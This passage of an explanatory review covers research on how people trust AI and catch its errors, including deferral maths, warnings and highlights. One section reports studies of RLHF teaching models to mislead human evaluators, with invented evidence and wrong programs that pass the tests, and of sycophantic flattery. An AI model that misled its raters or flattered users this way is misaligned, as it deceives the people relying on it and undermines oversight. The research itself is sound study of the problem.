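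How easy a task seems may also depend on the user's own ability. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, they chose one of two pictures, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again and learned whether they were right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Trust fell by an average of 5.0 points when people switched from a correct choice to the aid's wrong one, and by 4.2 when both their first choice and the aid's recommendation were wrong. The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

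### What people would pay after seeing errors

Lower ratings don't necessarily change what people do, so Anthis and colleagues measured how much 577 US adults would pay to use an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from simple chains of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork or other complication. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

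Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. A lower bid could not reduce the price, so people had good reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | Break-even bid at the same success rate |
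|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The break-even figures are the observed success rate multiplied by $0.50. Bids fell as errors increased, but by much less than the break-even figures did. People who had seen only one error bid far below what the tool's record seemed to justify. This may mean that a single error greatly reduces trust, but participants also had to write the instructions themselves, and may have doubted their own part in the task or disliked taking a risk. Everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't measure how bids differ between a perfect record and an imperfect one.

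The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to be clearly more damaging. Their estimate is not precise enough to rule out a difference of about 3 cents, which is how much two additional errors lowered bids.

The result also doesn't outright contradict the maths experiment. Participants thought AI was less useful to them in general after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones, so the errors on easy diagrams may have changed their opinions without much affecting their bids. Participants could also see which diagrams the tool failed on. Someone who watched it fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones might sensibly bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, and these changes would partly cancel out in the average.

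People unfamiliar with AI may react more strongly than the overall result suggests. After five easy errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid $0.09 less than those who did so at least weekly. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference was not consistent across the other conditions.

How an AI is presented may matter too. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people repeatedly chose between a human and an AI to solve maths problems. The AI was better at the hard problems and worse at the easy ones. When it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% ended up using it for every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". When a system behaves like a person, people seem to find it harder to accept that it is good at some things and poor at others.

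### Errors that users can put right

Users may lose less trust over a near-miss error because they can often correct it with little effort. In the picture experiment, Yang and colleagues looked at people who first chose correctly and then received wrong advice. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people followed the advice and by 3.7 when they kept their correct answer. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases, but people partly forgave it when it did no harm. A chatbot user who fixes a wrong date before sending a letter may be just as forgiving.

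Even so, a harmless mistake lowered trust about three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it in the matching situation (3.7 points compared with 1.2). The researchers had told participants that the aid was imperfect, so this asymmetry did not depend on an expectation of perfection. Participants also did not lose trust altogether. By the last trial, average trust was 82 out of 100 for an aid that was right 90% of the time, 74 for one that was right 80% of the time and 57 for one that was right 70% of the time. Trust in an AI system that makes an occasional small error may therefore recover after a few good answers.

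Being able to edit an output could have a similar effect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Most users of chatbots or coding assistants can edit the output, unlike participants in the original experiments on algorithm aversion, who had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none.

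Surveys of programmers, such as *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, fit the pattern of people complaining about near-miss errors but continuing to use the tools. The answers are evidence of what programmers have experienced and what annoys them, but can't show how many errors they catch. Surveys of current users also leave out anyone who stopped using the tools after a bad experience.

### Errors that nobody points out

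In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers made the error obvious by displaying the true outcome, letting participants see the road, or showing them both the question and the useless answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to trust when people have to find the errors themselves.

Participants in four experiments first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The questions were hard, and a separate group of students had got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation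 tested how much participants still relied on it.

| Information about the right answers | Persuaded by an assistant that had been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Given after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Not given | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the assistant that was always wrong when they got feedback, but without feedback they followed it about as readily as the one that was always right. They followed the wrong assistant slightly more, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. Even after four conversations, several of them about answers they had been confident in, people without feedback did not become more sceptical overall.

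In these experiments, the assistant argued for the wrong one of two options, rather than getting a single detail wrong in an otherwise correct answer. But the wrong options were plausible and the assistant defended them fluently, so the experiments show that algorithm aversion does not always appear after errors of this kind.

In the same experiments, participants relied heavily on the assistant in early conversations and relied on it less only when they received evidence that it was wrong. This gives little support to the idea that people begin with a general distrust of machines. In the fourth experiment, which gave feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. They also distinguished more sharply between accurate and inaccurate AI advisers than between accurate and inaccurate humans. Jones and colleagues describe this as AI benefiting more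 from a good record. It could equally mean that known mistakes reduce trust in an AI more than trust in a person, since trust in the AI began high and fell with its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found this pattern with statistical models.

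## Do errors become harder to catch as AI becomes more reliable?

The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments got no feedback, so they could not know that their assistant was always wrong. Most AI systems people use are right much more often, and following them is usually sensible. But the more reliable a system becomes, the less reason people have to look for its errors, so each remaining error is more likely to go unnoticed. The total number of unnoticed errors still usually falls, because the system makes fewer errors.

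### When it is reasonable to defer

Suppose a reader and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question and disagree, so exactly one of them is wrong. The reader is right 85% of the time and the AI is right with probability a, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. The chance that the AI is the one at fault is then:

P(AI wrong | they disagree) = 0.85(1 − a) ÷ [0.85(1 − a) + 0.15a]

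The term 0.85(1 − a) is the chance that the reader is right and the AI wrong, and 0.15a is the chance of the reverse.

| AI's accuracy | Questions on which they disagree | Disagreements in which the AI is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36% | 71% |
| 85% | 26% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 23% |
| 99% | 16% | 5% |

When a reader disagrees with the 95% accurate system, the reader is therefore mistaken about three times out of four. Doubting their own knowledge is usually right, although it becomes accommodation when the AI is wrong. Disagreement is still a useful warning, since it raises the chance that the system is wrong from 5% to 23%. A reader who can't check the answer should defer to the AI, but a reader who can check it has more reason to do so when they disagree.

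The 85% has to apply to the question at hand. A reader who knows a subject well enough to be right 99% of the time should expect the 95% accurate system to be wrong in 84% of their disagreements. If a question has more than two possible answers, the reader and the system may both be wrong.

Errors are correlated when the same thing misleads both the reader and the AI, such as the myth that Napoleon was tiny. Suppose the reader and the 95% accurate system are both wrong on the same 4% of questions, instead of the 0.75% expected by chance. The AI alone is then wrong on 1% of questions and the reader alone on 11%, so the AI is wrong in only 8% of disagreements. The reader disagrees with only 20% of the AI's errors, instead of the 85% expected if errors were independent. When the two agree, there is a 4.5% chance that both are wrong, which is close to the AI's overall error rate of 5%, so the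 reader's agreement adds almost no reassurance.

People often gain by deferring to AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), no worker was more accurate than an AI system that was right 85% of the time, and every worker improved after seeing its recommendations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that people answered 81.7% of questions correctly with AI systems, compared with slightly more than a third alone. When working with AI, they gave a final answer that differed from both of the AI answers they had seen only 7.7% of the time. Some switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but more switched from wrong to right.

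Other research finds that people defer too little to automation. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability warrants. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments with 89 people and seven artificial advisers, and concludes that people could make more use of such advice than they do.

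### When a check is worth the effort

A reader who can check an answer should do so when:

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice they must give before moving out. The lease says two months. To use invented figures, the chatbot's answer has a 3% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would cost $1,200. "One month" would be a near-miss error, and "ninety years" would be a blatant one.

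| Type of error and check | Chance of error | Chance of finding it | Loss avoided | Value of check | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss, reading the lease | 3% | 90% | $1,200 | $32.40 | $5.00 |
| Near-miss, rereading the answer | 3% | 5% | $1,200 | $1.80 | $0.50 |
| Blatant, rereading the answer | 3% | 100% | $1,200 | $36.00 | $0.50 |

A second look at the chatbot's answer is enough if it makes only blatant errors, but the tenant should read the lease if the chatbot makes near-miss errors.

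The rule gives the wrong result if the tenant misjudges any of its terms. A tenant who estimates the chance of error from past experience counts only the errors they noticed. If they noticed one in ten, they will put the chance at 0.3% and the value of reading the lease at $3.24, which is less than the cost of reading it. They then don't check the lease, so they never discover that their estimate is too low.

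A tenant who thinks that rereading the answer works as well as reading the lease will choose the quicker check, but rereading removes only $1.80 of an expected loss of $36. The tenant may also underestimate the loss because "one month" looks close to "two months", or expect to spend two hours looking for a clause that would take ten minutes to find.

*AI Mismatches* (2025), a method for spotting potential harms before developers build a system, similarly considers how often users expect errors, how serious the errors are and how easy they are to detect. It notes that users who expect frequent errors are prepared for them. For example, people expect more mistakes from Google Maps off-road than on well-mapped roads. Users get no such cue about a chatbot's near-miss error if its other answers have always seemed reliable.

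### Less effort with better AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) uses a similar rule to model a recruiter working with AI. The AI gives each candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have the probability density a·s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores are the mirror image, so a higher a means a more precise AI. A correct decision is worth 1, and the recruiter can either follow the score or investigate the candidate, which always reveals the truth but costs C. The recruiter therefore investigates only when the AI's chance of being wrong about a candidate is greater than C.

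The table works out the results for C = 0.1 and equal numbers of good and bad candidates.

| AI's accuracy by itself | Candidates investigated | AI errors that get through | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 4% | 10 |
| 85% | 49% | 11% | 16 |
| 95% | 16% | 19% | 9 |
| 99% | 3% | 24% | 2 |

As the AI improves, a larger share of its errors gets through. The number of wrong decisions first rises, because the recruiter investigates so much less, and then falls, because the AI makes so few errors. The recruiter skips the remaining candidates because investigating them would take more effort than it is worth to the recruiter, not out of carelessness. But an employer who is harmed by bad hires might want the recruiter to investigate more.

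In the model, the recruiter can tell from the scores which cases are doubtful. A chatbot user may not be able to tell which statements to check, because a near-miss error can read just like a correct one. If the AI in the model gave only a verdict, the recruiter would investigate every candidate when the AI was 85% accurate and none when it was 95% accurate, so wrong decisions would rise from 0 to 50 per 1,000.

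Dell'Acqua tested the model by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge the candidates' mathematical ability. Some had help from an AI that was about 85% accurate and others from one about 75% accurate, and they knew which they had. Those with the better AI judged the candidates less accurately. Those with the worse AI spent more time on the applications, made more effort and were less likely to follow its recommendations automatically. These effects came from the more experienced recruiters. But the two systems used different algorithms, so their errors may have differed in kind as well as in number.

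In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that a more reliable aid produced better results. They asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an aid that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. Many of the aid's errors were small, such as adding 10 minutes to a journey when bad conditions would add 14, or leaving out a relevant hazard.

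People with the more reliable aid decided faster and more accurately overall, but were more likely to accept its advice when it was wrong. A more detailed display of its calculations did not prevent this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an earlier experiment in which people also caught more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task manually.

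### What happens when mistakes cost money

If people consider how much a mistake matters when they decide how far to trust an AI, paying them for accuracy should make them more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, which included a test of this. Participants were all asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. A wrong colour still seems plausible to someone who doesn't remember the turtle.

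In the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. In the fifth, the AI's advice appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
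|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. They were also much more confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence from 0 to 100, unpaid participants averaged 76 with AI and 30 without it. Paid participants averaged 74 and 38.

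Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. When asking the AI was optional, payment also led them to ask it less often. In the fourth experiment, for example, they asked it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Payment had no significant effect on how often people declined in the third experiment, which mentioned the money only at the start. In the fourth, where a reminder appeared with every question, payment made people more willing to decline both with and without AI, but those with AI still declined far less often.

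Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, and lost an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question.

Someone who can answer only 28% of such questions alone has good reason to follow an AI that they expect to be right most of the time. That expectation wasn't foolish, since newer models were often right on five of the six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI can't be sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. The experiments show how much harm misplaced trust can do. They can't show how often people misplace their trust, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI got wrong, and they don't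 show whether people would decline as rarely with an AI that was usually right.

However, people with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that would have been right, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge.

People can sometimes tell good advice from bad, but not well. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports Shaw and Nave's experiment with 359 people. Participants who consulted a chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If each refusal to follow the advice counts as a judgment that it was wrong, d′ is only about 0.6.

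### The prevalence effect

People may also miss errors because errors are rare. People searching for a rare target are less likely to find it and quicker to decide that it is absent, which is called the prevalence effect (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015, *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*). In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of cases as when they appeared in 50%. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and security officers.

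Part of the effect can come from a sensible change of criterion. A reader who wants to make as few wrong judgments as possible should set the criterion at:

c = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

A reader with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who uses the best criterion for calling an answer wrong will miss 16% of the errors when half the answers are wrong, 54% when a tenth are wrong and 90% when one in a hundred is wrong. The reader's sensitivity stays the same, but the criterion requires stronger evidence when errors are rare. This criterion is best only if missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm, and missing a cancer or a wrong drug dose is usually far worse.

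Rewards can reduce the prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards differed between targets, but prevalence still influenced their searches more than reward did.

Adding more reviewers may not help either. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies the more common verdict. If each reviewer is more likely to miss a particular error than spot it, a majority vote of a larger panel is more likely to miss it too.

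Most of this evidence comes from images. A direct test with AI text would give several groups the same near-miss errors mixed with different numbers of correct answers. The reliability experiments are close to this test, since errors are rarer with a 90% reliable aid than with a 65% reliable one. But people also trust the more reliable aid more, so those experiments can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of trust.

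Psychologists have also studied AI help in searches for rare cancers, where the rare target is the cancer, not the AI's error. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* points out that an accurate system can reduce the prevalence effect. But Patterson and Kunar (2024) note in *The message matters* that missed cancers and false alarms both increase when such a system fails.

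In Nahar and colleagues' first experiment, two thirds of the answers were wrong. If the prevalence effect applies to text, people may catch an even smaller share of near-miss errors than they did there when a chatbot is wrong only once in a hundred answers.

### Training that rewards approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If people approve of an answer because they missed an error in it, the training rewards the error.

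Training that removes the errors people catch can make the remaining errors harder to catch on average, even if no individual error becomes more convincing. Suppose a model makes 50 blatant and 50 near-miss errors, and people catch 53% of the blatant ones and 29% of the near-miss ones, about the rates in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. If each round of training removes the errors people catch, about 5 blatant and 18 near-miss errors remain after three rounds. The total has fallen by more than three quarters, but near-miss errors now make up 78% of it instead of half.

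Training might also teach a model to make its errors more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

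| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. People put about as much effort into judging the outputs as before, or slightly more, but found the errors harder to detect. The answers included more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test.

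Later work cast serious doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the passages, so it could reward convincing arguments but had no way to check them against the text.

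Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used chatbot users' preferences, but with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it also didn't score better at the expense of accuracy. They did not ask people to judge the new answers or repeat the training for the other two cases in the table. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products. But they argue that the original experiment gives little indication of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

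There is better evidence that training on approval encourages models to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Readers are especially unlikely to catch an error that repeats their own mistake, so a sycophantic model's agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

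Not all such errors are subtle. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who told the model that they felt like a god and a prophet. The model's reply began "That's incredibly powerful."

### Fewer errors in total

A better AI can leave fewer uncaught errors even if people catch a smaller share of them. If an old system makes 100 errors and people catch 29% of them, 71 get through. A new system that makes 30% fewer errors would make only 70, so fewer would get through even if people stopped checking altogether. The same is true whenever the percentage drop in errors is larger than the percentage people used to catch.

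This helps explain why the two reliability experiments had different results. The better aid in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment reduced errors by 71%, from 35% to 10%, so people would have had to become much less careful to cancel out the gain. The better AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment reduced errors by only 40%, from 25% to 15%, so a smaller loss of effort could outweigh the gain. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people generally make faster and more accurate decisions with highly reliable aids than with less reliable ones. Aids that are right less than about 70–75% of the time can be worse than none.

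Making AI more reliable is more likely to backfire if it mainly removes errors that people would have caught anyway. Suppose one coding agent makes 90 visible errors and 10 silent ones. If programmers fix all the visible errors and 39% of the silent ones, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, about 6 remain. An agent that makes only 20 errors, all of them silent, would leave about 12.

People may also give a more reliable system more important work, so that each error they miss does more harm.

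## What makes people check a plausible answer, and does it help?

Researchers have tried to help people catch more AI errors by giving them links to sources, warnings, highlighted passages, lessons on a model's weaknesses and a second AI. Some of these measures may change only how suspicious people are, not how well they tell errors from correct answers. Checking for this requires knowing how often people wrongly reject correct answers, which not every study reports.

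### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Each person saw eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves. The table counts a participant's disagreement with Theta as a judgment that Theta was wrong. The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages.

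| Theta's answer came with | Disagreed when Theta was wrong | Disagreed when Theta was right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, so they mostly lowered people's criterion for accepting an answer. Links led people to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they improved sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

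The negative values arise because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The wrong answers were therefore more convincing from the start, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the values themselves.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people opened one, they rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers and 18.3% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 0.6. When they had links but didn't open any, they rejected 24.2% of the wrong answers and 25.2% of the right ones, for a d′ of about zero. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

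After opening a link, people still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised average confidence on those questions from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which puts only about half of the continent's people in Brazil. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. A contradiction is useful evidence of an error, but most people either missed it or accepted the answer anyway. None of the explanations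 for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

Questioning the chatbot further may not help much. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried the same questions again using follow-up requests such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight. Across both attempts, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

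### The effort of correcting an error

Reviewers may also let an error pass because reporting it takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. A typical suggestion read "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions other than those from the electricity a company buys.) The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, modelling the wrong ones on real mistakes by language models. Each person checked ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, four of which had wrong suggestions.

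In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants only had to mark a suggestion as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right value. Those who had to type it missed more errors but marked fewer correct suggestions as wrong. The abstract of the 2026 version, published in the Harvard Data Science Review, mentions only the missed errors. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra step (68% compared with 66%), but did not differ after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The added work seems to have made people less willing to object, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

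A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. However, 57% of the analysed suggestions were wrong, so rejecting a suggestion was more often right than wrong. With an AI that is rarely wrong, the same scepticism could lower accuracy.

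A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made little difference, and neither did the quality of the first three suggestions. In the film-question experiments, however, people with AI were more accurate when every answer could win or lose them money.

People caught most of the errors they could see on the screen, including 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of those in which the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or scope. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what to count, even though the rules were also on the screen. People also rejected one correct figure 79% of the time. Those reviewers were suspicious enough, but they lacked the knowledge of two ways to count emissions from electricity that they needed to recognise the figure as correct.

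### Warnings

The warning that Nahar and colleagues placed beside ChatGPT's answers modestly improved people's sensitivity to near-miss errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings with a simpler task in three experiments with 616 people.

Participants pretended to be doctors and classified images of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 images. It was wrong about all ten images with one mixture, such as 60% dark and 40% light, and right about the rest. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

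In the first experiment, some participants learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. The other two used a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives false alarms for the images with the opposite mixture, which were similarly hard to judge but came with correct advice. Figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

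| Experiment and information | Followed wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Errors on the same mixture later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| First: none | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Second: warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Second: none | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Third: warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Third: none | 35% | 3% | 24% |

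In the first two experiments, people who received a warning followed wrong advice less often and rejected correct advice only slightly more often, if at all. They seem to have become better at telling wrong advice from correct advice, which makes sense because they could find the error by looking carefully at the cells. But in the third experiment, the same general warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI.

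Vicente and Matute recommend telling users about an AI's risk of error instead of its accuracy, although their "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people after the AI was switched off. Their evidence is that people who had not seen the warning made significantly more errors than a group that never had AI advice, while people who had seen it did not. However, warned and unwarned users of the AI did not differ significantly from each other.

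The group without AI misclassified only 4% of the images on which the AI was wrong, so the task was easy. More than 80% of the people who used the AI in the third experiment, with or without a warning, said they had noticed it making mistakes. On average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. They still followed about a third of the wrong advice, so knowing in general that the AI could be wrong was evidently not enough to prevent this.

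### Highlighted passages

A more specific warning can point to the doubtful passage. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review by researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, describes an experiment with such warnings. Accenture's business researchers wrote two company profiles using text from ChatGPT and any other sources they liked. One group saw the ChatGPT text without highlighting. A second saw possible errors in orange and a list of missing information in blue. A third also saw text that was probably correct in purple.

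In the first task, people without highlighting missed 31% more errors than people with it, and in the second task they missed 10% more. The difference was larger for omissions. People noticed 17% of them without highlighting, 54% with only errors and omissions marked, and 48% with all three colours. Omissions were also the hardest errors to catch in the moral explanations that Park and colleagues studied, but here the blue list showed them.

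Marking only errors and omissions did not significantly increase the time people took, but adding the purple highlighting increased it by 43% in the first task and 61% in the second. The researchers give no figures for false alarms, such as correct statements that people removed. They also planted errors that they did not highlight, but do not report separately how many of those errors people caught. The results therefore don't rule out that people were less careful with unmarked text, as some breast-screening readers seem to have been when an AI failed to flag a cancer.

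The tool in this experiment was hypothetical, and the highlights came partly from people. An AI system may be less reliable at marking its own doubtful passages. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step in its reasoning or each word, or saw none. They could open links and search the web. The d′ values are calculated from the published estimates.

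| Uncertainty shown for | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% | 17.3% | 0.90 |
| Whole answer | 44.9% | 23.4% | 0.60 |
| Each step | 48.1% | 18.0% | 0.87 |
| Each word | 42.7% | 11.4% | 1.02 |

None of the confidence displays made people significantly more accurate. Marking each word made them agree with the AI more often. When each step was marked, people checked less, opening links for 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7% and searching the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people judged the answer's reliability from the display instead of looking for outside evidence. The display was a poor substitute for that evidence because language models' reported confidence is often high even when their answers are wrong.

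Highlights can also make an answer more convincing. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with the facts supporting each answer highlighted. The highlights sped up checking but tended to make the students believe the answer was correct.

### Lessons on where a model fails

If a model's mistakes are concentrated in certain subjects, people could learn to be careful with those subjects and trust the model elsewhere. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a group of questions is worth teaching people about:

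coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

A lesson about a group of questions leaves most errors untouched if the group has low coverage, and makes people distrust many correct answers if it has a low error ratio. The researchers set a minimum error ratio of 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one question in three wrong. In a collection of 4,900 school maths problems, five groups met this standard for GPT-3.5 and together contained 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a better but also old model, only one group did, with 11.2% of the errors. Such lessons may therefore cover a smaller share of errors as models improve.

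To test the lessons, the researchers showed 20 people 20 multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each. They then studied the lessons, which described the model's strengths and weaknesses, and saw the same questions again. Eighteen participants got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large. But the study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without the lessons, and most of the participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

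The lessons also made people less accurate on some topics. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit the question. Stringham and colleagues don't separate overlooked failures from false alarms.

In an earlier experiment with the same descriptions, Mozannar and colleagues found that lessons did not help people answer such questions more accurately with AI. The two results are compatible, since people can learn when the model is likely to be wrong, and so when to check it, without knowing the right answer.

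### Help from a second AI

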